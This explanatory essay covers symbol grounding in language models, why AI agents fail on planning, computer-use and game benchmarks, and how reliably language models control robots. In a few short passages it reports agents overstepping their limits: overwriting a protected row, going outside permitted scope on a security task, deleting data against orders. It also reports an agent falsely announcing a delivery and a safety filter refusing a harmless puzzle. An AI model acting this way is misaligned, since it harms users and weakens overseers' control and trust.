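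A strong enough pattern can even reveal which word goes with which picture. In the example, "truck" is easy to place because it is far from both of the others, while telling "cat" from "kitten" depends on a difference of only 0.1. With more items, each one has a more distinctive pattern. Schnaus and colleagues tried this with ten categories and no paired examples. A computer can check all of the roughly 3.6 million possible matchings, and the best result was 100% correct. Their more scalable method classified 51.1% of images correctly in a standard test with ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing. Lample and colleagues similarly produced word-for-word translations between English and Italian without a bilingual dictionary.

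This weakens the intuition behind Harnad's dictionary. A large enough body of text contains so much structure that somebody could match it to a similar map of the world, but they would need to have that map already. Schnaus and colleagues had a network trained on pictures, and Harnad's codebreakers had a first language. A network trained only on text has no second map to match with its own. The results therefore show that text contains enough information to work out what many words refer to, but not that a text-only model's words already refer to anything.

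The strength of the evidence varies a lot. When He and colleagues compared language models with the brain activity of people listening to stories, the better of two models had an average correlation of only about 0.09. Ramidi and Scharp also consider more mundane explanations for the similarities, which could come from the training methods, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth. People take the photos and write the text used for training, so even networks trained on different data learn from what interests people.

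Huh and colleagues go much further, proposing in their Platonic Representation Hypothesis that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Ramidi and Scharp interpret this as a claim about reality's fundamental structure, and reject it. The word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the Portuguese word has the same neighbours, although there are no dragons. Other shared concepts depend on how people describe the world. "Tomorrow will be twice as hot as today" is true in Celsius if the temperature rises from 5 to 10 degrees, but false in Fahrenheit, where the same rise is from 41 to 50.

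Ramidi and Scharp think that shared structure can nevertheless help solve the grounding problem and that it undermines the octopus argument. But their own dragon example limits how far shared structure can do either. If a word with no referent can have the same place in every map, having a place isn't enough for reference.

### What would settle it?

The positions differ partly because they count different things as grounding, so they also call for different evidence.

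| Position | What counts as grounding | What would show that a system has it |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Words built up from categories the system can perceive | It recognizes and names real things, and uses the words to match |
| Bender and Koller | A link between text and what speakers intend | It learned from more than text, in a way that supplied the link |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Internal states that learning preserved because they carry information about things | Its training history, plus experiments that change those states and alter its output |
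| Incao and colleagues | Experience that is bodily, continuous and social | It develops through its own actions and its dealings with others |
| Floridi and colleagues | First-hand experience and responsibility for claims | Nothing in its output could show this alone |
| Ma and Narayanan | Consistent feedback that ties symbols to an outside environment | It learns which of its actions change that environment |
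| Ramidi and Scharp | Partly, a structure that different kinds of data share | Its map matches maps learned from other data, though dragons pass this test too |

Researchers can test some of this by changing a model's internal states, as they did with Othello-GPT, or by measuring how closely two maps agree. But no experiment can decide whether borrowed reference counts as reference, or whether reference requires experience.

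The case that a model's words refer to something is strongest when an agent can act on the thing it names and receive the result, as it can with a file. For parcels and bears, the case depends on how far a speaker's words can get their reference from other people's use of them, and the uranium example only partly supports Coelho Mollo and Millière on this point. An agent could be right 99% of the time or 60% of the time whether or not its words refer to anything, so whether weak grounding makes agents fail is a separate question.

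## Does poor grounding explain the failures?

Weak grounding could make agents fail even if philosophers never settle what words refer to. The causal claim is that agents fail because they lack a dependable link between their representations and the current state of the environment. A car's navigation system can fail this way in a tunnel, where it loses the satellite signal, stops tracking the car, and gives bad directions.

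Almost any mistake can be described afterwards as a loss of contact with reality, so the claim that poor grounding explains the failures has to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. It makes at least three. First, an agent that relies on familiar word associations instead of the facts in front of it should fail when only the names change. Second, an agent with a weak link to the current state should lose track of it over many steps, even if the agent knows the rules. Third, agents should have particular trouble when they have to perceive the environment for themselves, as on a screen.

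### Planning with meaningless names

Researchers have tested the first prediction with Blocksworld, an old toy problem in AI planning. Blocks stand on a table, some in stacks. A hand moves one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it. Suppose block B is on block A, and the goal is to have A on B. The solution takes four steps: unstack B from A, put B down, pick A up, and stack A on B.

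*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, includes versions of such problems in which misleading words or random strings replace the usual names. The version with misleading words is called Mystery Blocksworld. In the rules printed in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a model may "attack" an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and there is "harmony". Afterwards "pain" is true of the object and the other three facts are false. This is the renamed rule for picking up a block, which must be clear and on the table while the hand is empty. The solution to the example becomes "feast B from A, succumb B, attack A, overcome A from B". A standard planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, treats the original and renamed versions as the same problem.

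In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), models of the GPT-3 generation found the shortest plan for at most 8 of 600 disguised problems. A safety filter stopped Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from answering a Mystery Blocksworld problem because it rated the content as possibly dangerous.

Reasoning models did better in 2024. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% with misleading words in place of the usual names, and 37.3% with random strings. Earlier models had scored zero on the random strings. But the problems were small, with three to five blocks and at most 16 steps, and replacing the names with random strings still cut o1-preview's score by more than half.

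In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder tasks. They generated 360 new ones in eight areas, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a separate program. Scorpion Maidu, in the first row below, is a standard planner that won a track of the 2023 planning competition.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
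|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The written reasoning of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, shows that it often recognized four of the eight disguised areas from their structure alone. For instance, it identified a grid with things to push as the puzzle game Sokoban. It may then have drawn on similar problems from its training. But with the disguise it solved seven fewer tasks in those four areas and seven fewer in the four it never recognized, so recognition can't have kept its score up. Some of the remaining drop may be chance, since in one area, Transport, it solved four more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. It also used many more tokens on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its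 limit of 65,536.

So the first prediction was right about the models of 2023 but is nearly wrong about the best model in this table. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 did so much better than GPT-4.1 because it was trained on problems that require reasoning, which is a different remedy from grounding a model through contact with real blocks. A person would probably also plan worse with "feast" and "succumb" than with "unstack" and "put down", and that wouldn't mean the person had lost touch with the world.

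These tests leave out a large part of the claim that poor grounding causes the failures. The prompt describes the whole starting position, and only the plan can change it, so the model never has to find out where a block is.

### Losing the place on a good map

The second prediction is about keeping track of a situation as it changes. Othello-GPT showed that a network can build a usable picture of a game board from a list of moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that such pictures can be much less coherent than they appear.

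Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north, north-west, east. The networks never received a map. After training, nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and they could often find the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that the predicted turns implied, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above other streets. When the researchers forced the taxi to detour, the networks' performance dropped sharply.

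Legal next moves are weak evidence that a network has a good map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that hold 1,000 disks each. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, so a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make legal moves in more than 99% of positions. They therefore proposed stricter tests. For example, if two routes end at the same intersection, every legal continuation of one is also legal after the other, and a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. Their network often failed to do this, and networks trained on Othello and logic puzzles had similar problems. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues reported the same kind of mismatch in a physics model, which predicted well but had learned the wrong laws.

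In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of one of the taxi networks and found an accurate map, despite what had until recently looked like good evidence that the networks had no proper one. They identified the pattern of activity that stood for each intersection, and could read it with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The network also used these patterns to choose its moves. When the researchers changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the network made the move that would have reached the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The results for streets were a little less clear. When the researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection and then a legal move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for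 77% of streets and was in the top five for 93%.

The network failed because it lost track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their patterns overlap. On an ordinary ride, the pattern for the true position dominates. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, that pattern weakens and interference from the others grows. The network then sometimes chooses a turn that would be legal at some other intersection. This situation almost never occurred in training. It made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the rides used to reconstruct the map. Most mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. Even so, 8.5% of the map-reconstruction rides included an impossible move, as did about a quarter of the rides with forced detours.

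Beckmann and colleagues then repaired the link between representation and position. Clearing the interference removed between 63% and 90% of the probability of an illegal move, depending on the type of failure, and strengthening the pattern for the true position also helped. This is the most direct evidence for the causal claim, because the repair eliminated most of the failures without changing the map. The claim still needs careful wording, because the network had a good map of Manhattan's streets but lacked a dependable record of where it was.

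The new analysis also weakens one of the stricter tests, which checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146, the network's internal position was correct after both routes. It lost track of its position later, when the continuations led it into long, unfamiliar rides. Vafa and colleagues' practical warning still stands, because an accurate internal map doesn't help a passenger if the taxi still tries to turn where there is no street.

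It isn't clear how far this applies to a commercial agent. The taxi network has to infer its position from a list of turns, whereas an agent can look at the screen again.

### Good eyesight, stale information

The third prediction can be tested on agents that operate computers, and its simplest version fails. ScreenSpot-Pro measures whether a model can find the right button or icon in a screenshot. OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. The best models no longer have major trouble finding things on a still screen.

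Completing a task is harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expenses claim using a policy document, receipts, bank records and an old report, and an email may arrive partway through that changes what it should claim.

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on this benchmark is a partial score, not the share of tasks it completed, and it covers only the tasks that work without internet access. Epoch AI explains that the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints an agent passes. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent must pass all of them to complete it. OpenAI's launch announcement gives no completion rate for Astra, but other systems' results show how far apart the two measures can be. The figures come from *OSWorld 2.0* and from Steel.dev, which tracks published results.

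| System | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, and Anthropic changed some of the tasks and grading for Fable 5.1. Still, Astra probably completes about a third of the tasks. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists Astra's 72.6% alongside both of Fable's figures and names Astra the winner at computer use, but the figures don't support that conclusion.

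The benchmark's designers read through the runs of earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to find out why they failed. The agents could mostly click, type and write code well enough. They did worst when they had to work out something nobody had stated, track many items at once, choose between conflicting records or notice that the situation had changed. In one task about purchase orders, a chat message replaces a rule while the agent is working on another request, and a correction then changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed an approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row.

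This is the failure the causal claim describes. The agent kept acting on outdated information, even though everything it needed was on the computer and it could read it.

Some failures do involve perception, when timing matters. On a hotel booking page, for example, an advertisement drifts across the screen. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot and clicks there, but the button has already moved. A person closes the advertisement without thinking. Partly for this reason, only 11% of the tasks that people can finish in under half an hour were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard.

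Other failures on the same benchmark have little to do with the link to the environment. In a task to build a 3D part from an engineering drawing, agents read the dimensions but made a plausible bracket with the wrong geometry. In another task, an agent correctly noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and ended up filling the disk.

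### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests all three predictions together. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out how the game behaves by pressing things and watching what happens, and then win. A language model receives each frame as text, so it can't rely on familiar names, and it has to keep track of the game over many moves.

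The score depends on efficiency as well as success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level as (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the number of actions a person needs to finish the level and *a* is the number the AI needs. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An agent with a very low score may therefore have finished some levels, but it can't have finished many of them efficiently.

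Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark...*, reports that when the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. This seemed to strongly support the grounding explanation, because the models did very badly in a world they had never read about.

The result lasted about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In the adapted runs at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes an ARC Prize score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup.

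The gap between the two setups is better evidence about the cause of failure than either score alone. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and summarizes the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same change with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the text passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

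OpenAI had an interest in blaming the test software for a low score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also suggest that the software lowered it. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to save at that setting, so the fuller record of earlier moves may matter as much as the saved reasoning. Neither organization published scores that separate the two effects. Companies other than the model's developer can also add memory. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that Nvidia reached 100% by adding memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% without them.

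Astra's notes are an example of a working link. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, whether they are carrying anything and which way they face. When ARC Prize let it run code, it also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it then observed.

The games are still an easy environment in some ways, because their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, was pleased that Astra builds explicit models of its environment but called the robustness of those models the key open question. Many other language models remain very weak at these games. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of static puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.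 ARC Prize's list mixes scores from both setups, so some of the gaps between models may come from the software around them.

### How much does grounding explain?

Whether poor grounding explains the failures depends on the kind of grounding. If it means experience of the physical world, the evidence is mostly against this explanation. Astra improved from 62.7% to 99.9% on the same games without a camera or a body. Gemini 3.1 Pro plans almost as well with random strings as with ordinary words.

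If grounding means a dependable link to the current state, poor grounding explains much more, but limited context is then one of its causes. An agent that can't remember what it has already tried can't reliably tell what state its task is in. OpenClaw's inbox deletions probably began this way, after compaction removed the instruction to wait. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out important details. In its coding tool Codex, Astra can now keep separate notes and search the older text.

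Unclear instructions explain fewer of the failures on these benchmarks. Two people completed each OSWorld 2.0 task from start to finish before the designers accepted it, so the instructions were good enough for a person, although six tasks left out something the agent was supposed to ask for. ARC-AGI-3 provides no instructions, and the best agents now do very well on it. Clearer wording did make agents more consistent in the earlier desktop tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, so unclear wording remains a factor, but a smaller one.

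Training incentives are the strongest alternative to poor grounding, because they could explain why an agent with good information doesn't use it. The OSWorld 2.0 agents often guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Training that rewarded work for looking finished would probably produce this behavior. OpenAI also tested whether models would go outside their permitted scope when a cybersecurity task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Better perception is unlikely to explain the difference, which OpenAI attributes to its alignment work. But Astra is also a more capable model, and nobody has tested the effect of changing only the reward.

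Stale or lost information probably causes a large share of the failures on long computer tasks, a small share of planning failures when the whole problem is in the prompt, and few of the cases in which an agent knowingly exceeds its instructions. The Replit deletion, for instance, happened while the order to change nothing was apparently still in the agent's input. A more precise estimate is hard to make because the OSWorld 2.0 analysis records the kind of difficulty that stopped each agent, but not its cause. An agent that misses a new chat message may have forgotten to check, run out of room in its input to keep the message, or learned in training that checking isn't rewarded.

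## How reliable are language models that control robots?

Robots controlled by language models can now pick up and put down rigid objects fairly dependably, but they still fail often when the material is soft, the fit is tight or the job has many stages. Developers use two main designs. In one, a language model picks each step from a list of skills the robot already has. In the other, a single network turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

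### Choosing from a list of skills

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, introduced SayCan, a Google system for a one-armed robot on wheels. Each of its skills is a short action with a description, such as "find a sponge". SayCan gives every skill a score:

score = *p*(useful next step | instruction) × *p*(success | present state)

The first number is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step. A separate network, trained on successful and failed practice attempts, computes the second number from the camera image.

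Suppose somebody has spilled a drink and asks for help, and there is no sponge in view. The scores might look like this:

| Skill | Useful | Will succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model ranks "pick up the sponge" first, but the robot can't grasp a sponge it hasn't found, so SayCan chooses "find a sponge". It then adds that step to the text and scores every skill again. Once the sponge is in view, picking it up is much more likely to succeed and will probably get the highest score. The loop ends when "done" scores highest. The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, so it ignores the chance that a failed grasp knocks the sponge behind the counter.

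Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, and people judged both the plan and the result. In a mock kitchen where the robot had trained, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for instructions that depended on the state of the robot and the room. On longer jobs, the language model often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects.

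### From images to movements

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, doesn't need a list of skills. Google's RT-2, which Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares to GPT-3 in its importance for the field, came out in July 2023. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that Google took a language model that could already process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. A VLA like RT-2 works in a loop:

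1. The network converts the camera image into vectors, the same form in which it represents words.
2. It processes them together with the instruction, such as moving a banana to the number 3.
3. It outputs numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper.
4. The robot moves, the camera takes a new image, and the loop repeats.

RT-2 outputs its movements as tokens, like words. The range of each movement is divided into small steps, and each step has its own token. If a range of 20 centimetres has 256 steps, each step is about 0.8 millimetres. The network has to produce the tokens one after another, which takes time. The largest RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

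Many newer VLAs output continuous numbers instead. π0.7, from the US start-up Physical Intelligence, combines a language model of four billion parameters with an "action expert" of 860 million parameters that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. In a common method called flow matching, the action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them over a few rounds until they form a smooth series of movements. It produces all the movements in the series, called an action chunk, together. Long chunks save time, but the last movements in a chunk rely on an image that is out of date.

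Le Fil Robotique's *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measured the speed of 18 open VLAs on two computers that could be used on board a robot. The slowest setup took 82 times as long as the fastest on one computer and 157 times as long on the other. A smaller model isn't necessarily faster, since the number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation and the method of generating actions mattered more.

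Google DeepMind's latest VLA is Gemini Robotics 2.5. The company's own November announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), presents it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google also makes a separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER, so its robots can combine the two designs.

General-purpose models have recently started to do this work too. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, briefly topped the ranking on the robot benchmark *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Astra can specify exact gripper positions itself, but it stops for seconds at a time to compute the next movement.

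### Passing the butter

Andon Labs tested planning separately, using a robot so simple that movement was hardly a problem. In Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues' *Butter-Bench* (2025), a language model controls a wheeled robot with cameras and no arm. The model can request movements, photos and maps, and exchange messages with people. The main task is to fetch butter from the kitchen and deliver it to somebody in the office. Five smaller tasks test parts of the main one.

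Six models each attempted every task five times. Three people also drove the robot from a web page, using the same tools as the models and without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Best model on that task | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 100% |
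| Wait until somebody confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Split a long route into short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

People averaged a 95% completion rate, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. The ranking of the models is much less certain than this gap, since Gemini completed 12 of its 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.1 completed 11. Claude's 60% on the route task also owed a lot to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line to the target, even when walls were in the way, and the failed attempts sometimes moved the robot around the corner by accident.

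Many failures were social, such as when Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and docked six seconds later, before anybody could have taken it. Extra training for robotics didn't help Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, which averaged only 27%. Poor movement control also caused trouble sometimes. One model drove the robot off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning.

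The models Andon Labs tested are more than a year old, and it doesn't appear to have published a newer round of tests. Route-finding has probably improved since then. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) found that Astra reached the goal in 92% of simulated trials that required following written directions. Those trials don't show whether Astra would notice that a colleague was absent.

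### A moved camera or a different word

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can do very well on a benchmark and fail after a small change to the scene. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven things in a set of simulated tabletop tasks, including the lighting, the camera position and the wording of the instruction. Moving the camera or changing the robot's starting pose lowered success rates the most. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites success rates falling from over 90% to below 30% when the camera moved.

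Newer models can still have this weakness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives its developers' own results for a model called w²VLA:

| Change | Drop in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rewording | 0 |
| Image noise | 0.5 |
| Background | 1.1 |
| Lighting | 1.6 |
| Position of objects | 21.3 |
| Camera position | 78.8 |

w²VLA succeeded only 9.8% of the time after the camera moved. *AnyCamVLA* attributes this kind of failure to overfitting. The network learns to match movements to flat images without being told where the camera is. If the camera shifts to the right, a cup that hasn't moved appears further left, and the robot may reach for the wrong place. Models that also use a camera on the robot's wrist handle such shifts better. A household robot is likely to encounter many new viewpoints, unlike a factory robot, whose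 cameras can be bolted down.

Rewording the instruction seems harmless in this table. In *LIBERO-Plus*, it lowered scores by about 25 points on average, less than most other changes did. The researchers suspect the effect was smaller because the models partly ignore the instruction and guess the task from the scene, which can work when each scene has only one likely task.

Changing a single term in an instruction can still greatly affect a robot's success rate. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Cui, 2026) reports that π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, succeeded 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". An average over many rewordings can hide a drop this large. Cui used a language model to rewrite each instruction in wording that had worked before, which raised π0.5's success on familiar tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% without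 retraining.

*RobustVLA* (2025) found that slight errors in a robot's motor calibration or short delays could also cause large failures in ordinary VLAs. Most of these tests used simulations, which make it easy to change one thing at a time but leave out much of what happens to a real robot.

### Records from real robots

The most useful figure for a buyer would be the number of hours a robot works between human interventions, but companies rarely publish it. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) relays the company's report that a robot at a laundry ran autonomously 92% of the time. In an eight-hour day, the other 8% is about 38 minutes, which could mean a 30-second intervention about every six minutes or a ten-minute intervention about four times a day. The same report describes a warehouse robot packing 165 items an hour with "minimal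 human intervention", which is too vague to convert into a rate.

Results from unfamiliar homes are older. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025) summarizes an interview in which Physical Intelligence said π0.5 succeeded 50% to 80% of the time on tasks such as cleaning a kitchen. The company wanted a success rate of 98% to 99% before selling to consumers. Even at 98%, a robot that does 20 chores a day would fail about once every two and a half days. The company has since announced that *π0.7* (2026) can perform some tasks that weren't in its training data, including using new kitchen appliances.

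The success rates Google reported for July's Gemini Robotics 2 vary widely with the movement. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* lists rates of 89.6% for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper, 40% for handling a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand, and 36% for screwing in a light bulb with the same hand.

Independent trials of Astra on real robots found a similar pattern. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the Joint Research Team (2026) connected Astra to eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without training it for any of them. People judged the results, and most trials had a one-hour limit.

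| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one type of arm) | 2 of 4 |
| Driving around and searching | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

These samples are small, so even with 17 successes in 18 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 73%. But the difference between placing objects and inserting plugs is far too large to be due to chance.

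### What physical action adds

A simulated robot can keep trying with few consequences. When the Joint Research Team gave Astra up to ten times the normal number of steps, its success on RoboDojo's simulated tasks roughly tripled, because it could notice a failed grasp and try again. Retrying didn't help when the first attempt had done lasting damage. In one run, a cup tipped over and spilled. Astra stood it up and resumed pouring, but the spill had already ruined the task. On a real robot, failed attempts can also break things or trigger a safety stop that ends the trial.

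The simulator also pauses while the model computes. The normal RoboDojo limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but a run within them took Astra an average of 55 minutes to compute. With the larger allowance, a run took more than three hours on average. In the Galbot Team's walking test, a 30-second run needed 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. A real robot cannot be paused this way and would have fallen long before the second call.

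To measure the effect of this delay, the Joint Research Team built a simulated apartment where time keeps running. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the decision took eight seconds, and it didn't get the burner off until about 90 seconds after the egg was ready, when the egg had already charred. Computer agents also have the problem of stale information, but here the model's own computing time makes the information stale.

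Tasks that involve contact are difficult because a camera shows where a robot's finger is but not how hard it is pressing. On one real robot, the finger motors stalled under load during repeated grasps and reached 62 °C, which interrupted the attempt. On another arm, two of the three trials of inserting a plug ended in a collision fault. Astra couldn't recover from such faults by itself.

Finally, robot data is scarce. According to Lee, GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Most of that text was already on the internet, but people had to record each of RT-2's 130,000 demonstrations with a robot. A new task often has no demonstrations. With one pair of robotic hands, Astra failed all three of its first grasping attempts, then succeeded in three out of three after a person wrote grasp instructions for it.

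Demonstrations also leave out things people don't need to do. A human operator can usually see the whole scene, so recordings rarely show a robot moving its camera for a better view. When Astra had to put a flower in a vase, the hand holding the flower blocked its view of the opening. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera had a view into the vase, then inserted the flower. On a one-armed robot, it dropped the flower beside the vase.

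### Choosing an action or carrying it out?

Robots controlled by the best current models fail more often at carrying out an action than at choosing it, at least on short tasks. In older systems, failures were more evenly split between the two. SayCan, for example, chose a wrong plan for 19% of tasks in a real kitchen and failed to carry out a correct plan for another 21%. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using drawers, the system planned all 21 tasks correctly but completed only a third of them.

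The Galbot Team's simulations separate the two abilities more clearly by comparing Astra with π0.5 and with a combination in which Astra checks and corrects π0.5's movements.

| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, two-armed tasks (success rate) | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, mostly simple pick-and-place (success rate) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Five-fingered hands (partial score out of 100) | 44 | 17 | 62 |

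Astra hardly needs help with simple objects. With five-fingered hands it does much worse than π0.5, yet π0.5 improves a lot when Astra corrects about 12% of its steps. So Astra often knows what should happen next without being able to make the fingers do it. On RoboDojo, Astra alone scored 100 out of 100 for sorting objects into classes but only 12 for building a tower. (π0.5's success rate on RoboDojo comes from published results, which the Galbot Team adjusted to match its selection of tasks.)

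Walking is even harder for language models. In Anthropic's own tests, general-purpose models couldn't control humanoid robots without a separate network already trained for movement, though newer models were getting better at handling objects.

SayCan's robot needed a fixed list of skills because its language model couldn't produce movements, but such a list can now hold a good model back. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a real two-armed robot with 20 scenes per test. When Astra controlled the movements directly, it put the right object in the right container 90% of the time. When it could only choose from preset motions using text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test with one object and one container. The tests were small, and Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells data to AI developers, but the gap is wide.

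Robots also fail when the model wrongly concludes that an action worked. Astra treated a mug as hung because its handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, and the mug ended up on the table. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's planning model is 57.4% accurate at classifying how far a task has progressed, and claims that this beats competing models. A robot that can't tell whether a step succeeded will sometimes abandon a job halfway or keep disturbing finished work.

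On longer household jobs, choosing what to do becomes a problem again. In the simulated apartment, Astra opened the refrigerator to put away milk, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. While tidying a desk, it moved a book correctly but knocked other things to the floor with the robot's arm. The Joint Research Team describes only a few such episodes, too few to estimate a failure rate. But the robot could easily have closed the refrigerator door, so better motors or more training in grasping wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

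## Would bodies or world models make agents more reliable?

Some researchers trace mistakes such as leaving a refrigerator door open to how the models learned. They think agents would be more dependable if they learned by acting through a body, or if they had a world model, which predicts how an action will change the environment. People often propose the two together, but the roboticist who made the best-known case for bodies wanted robots to manage largely without internal models.

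### The case for bodies

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) criticized the usual way of programming robots at the time, in which a program turned sensor readings into a symbolic description of the room and used it to plan. Brooks thought robots could mostly do without such a description, because "the world is its own best model". The room itself is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

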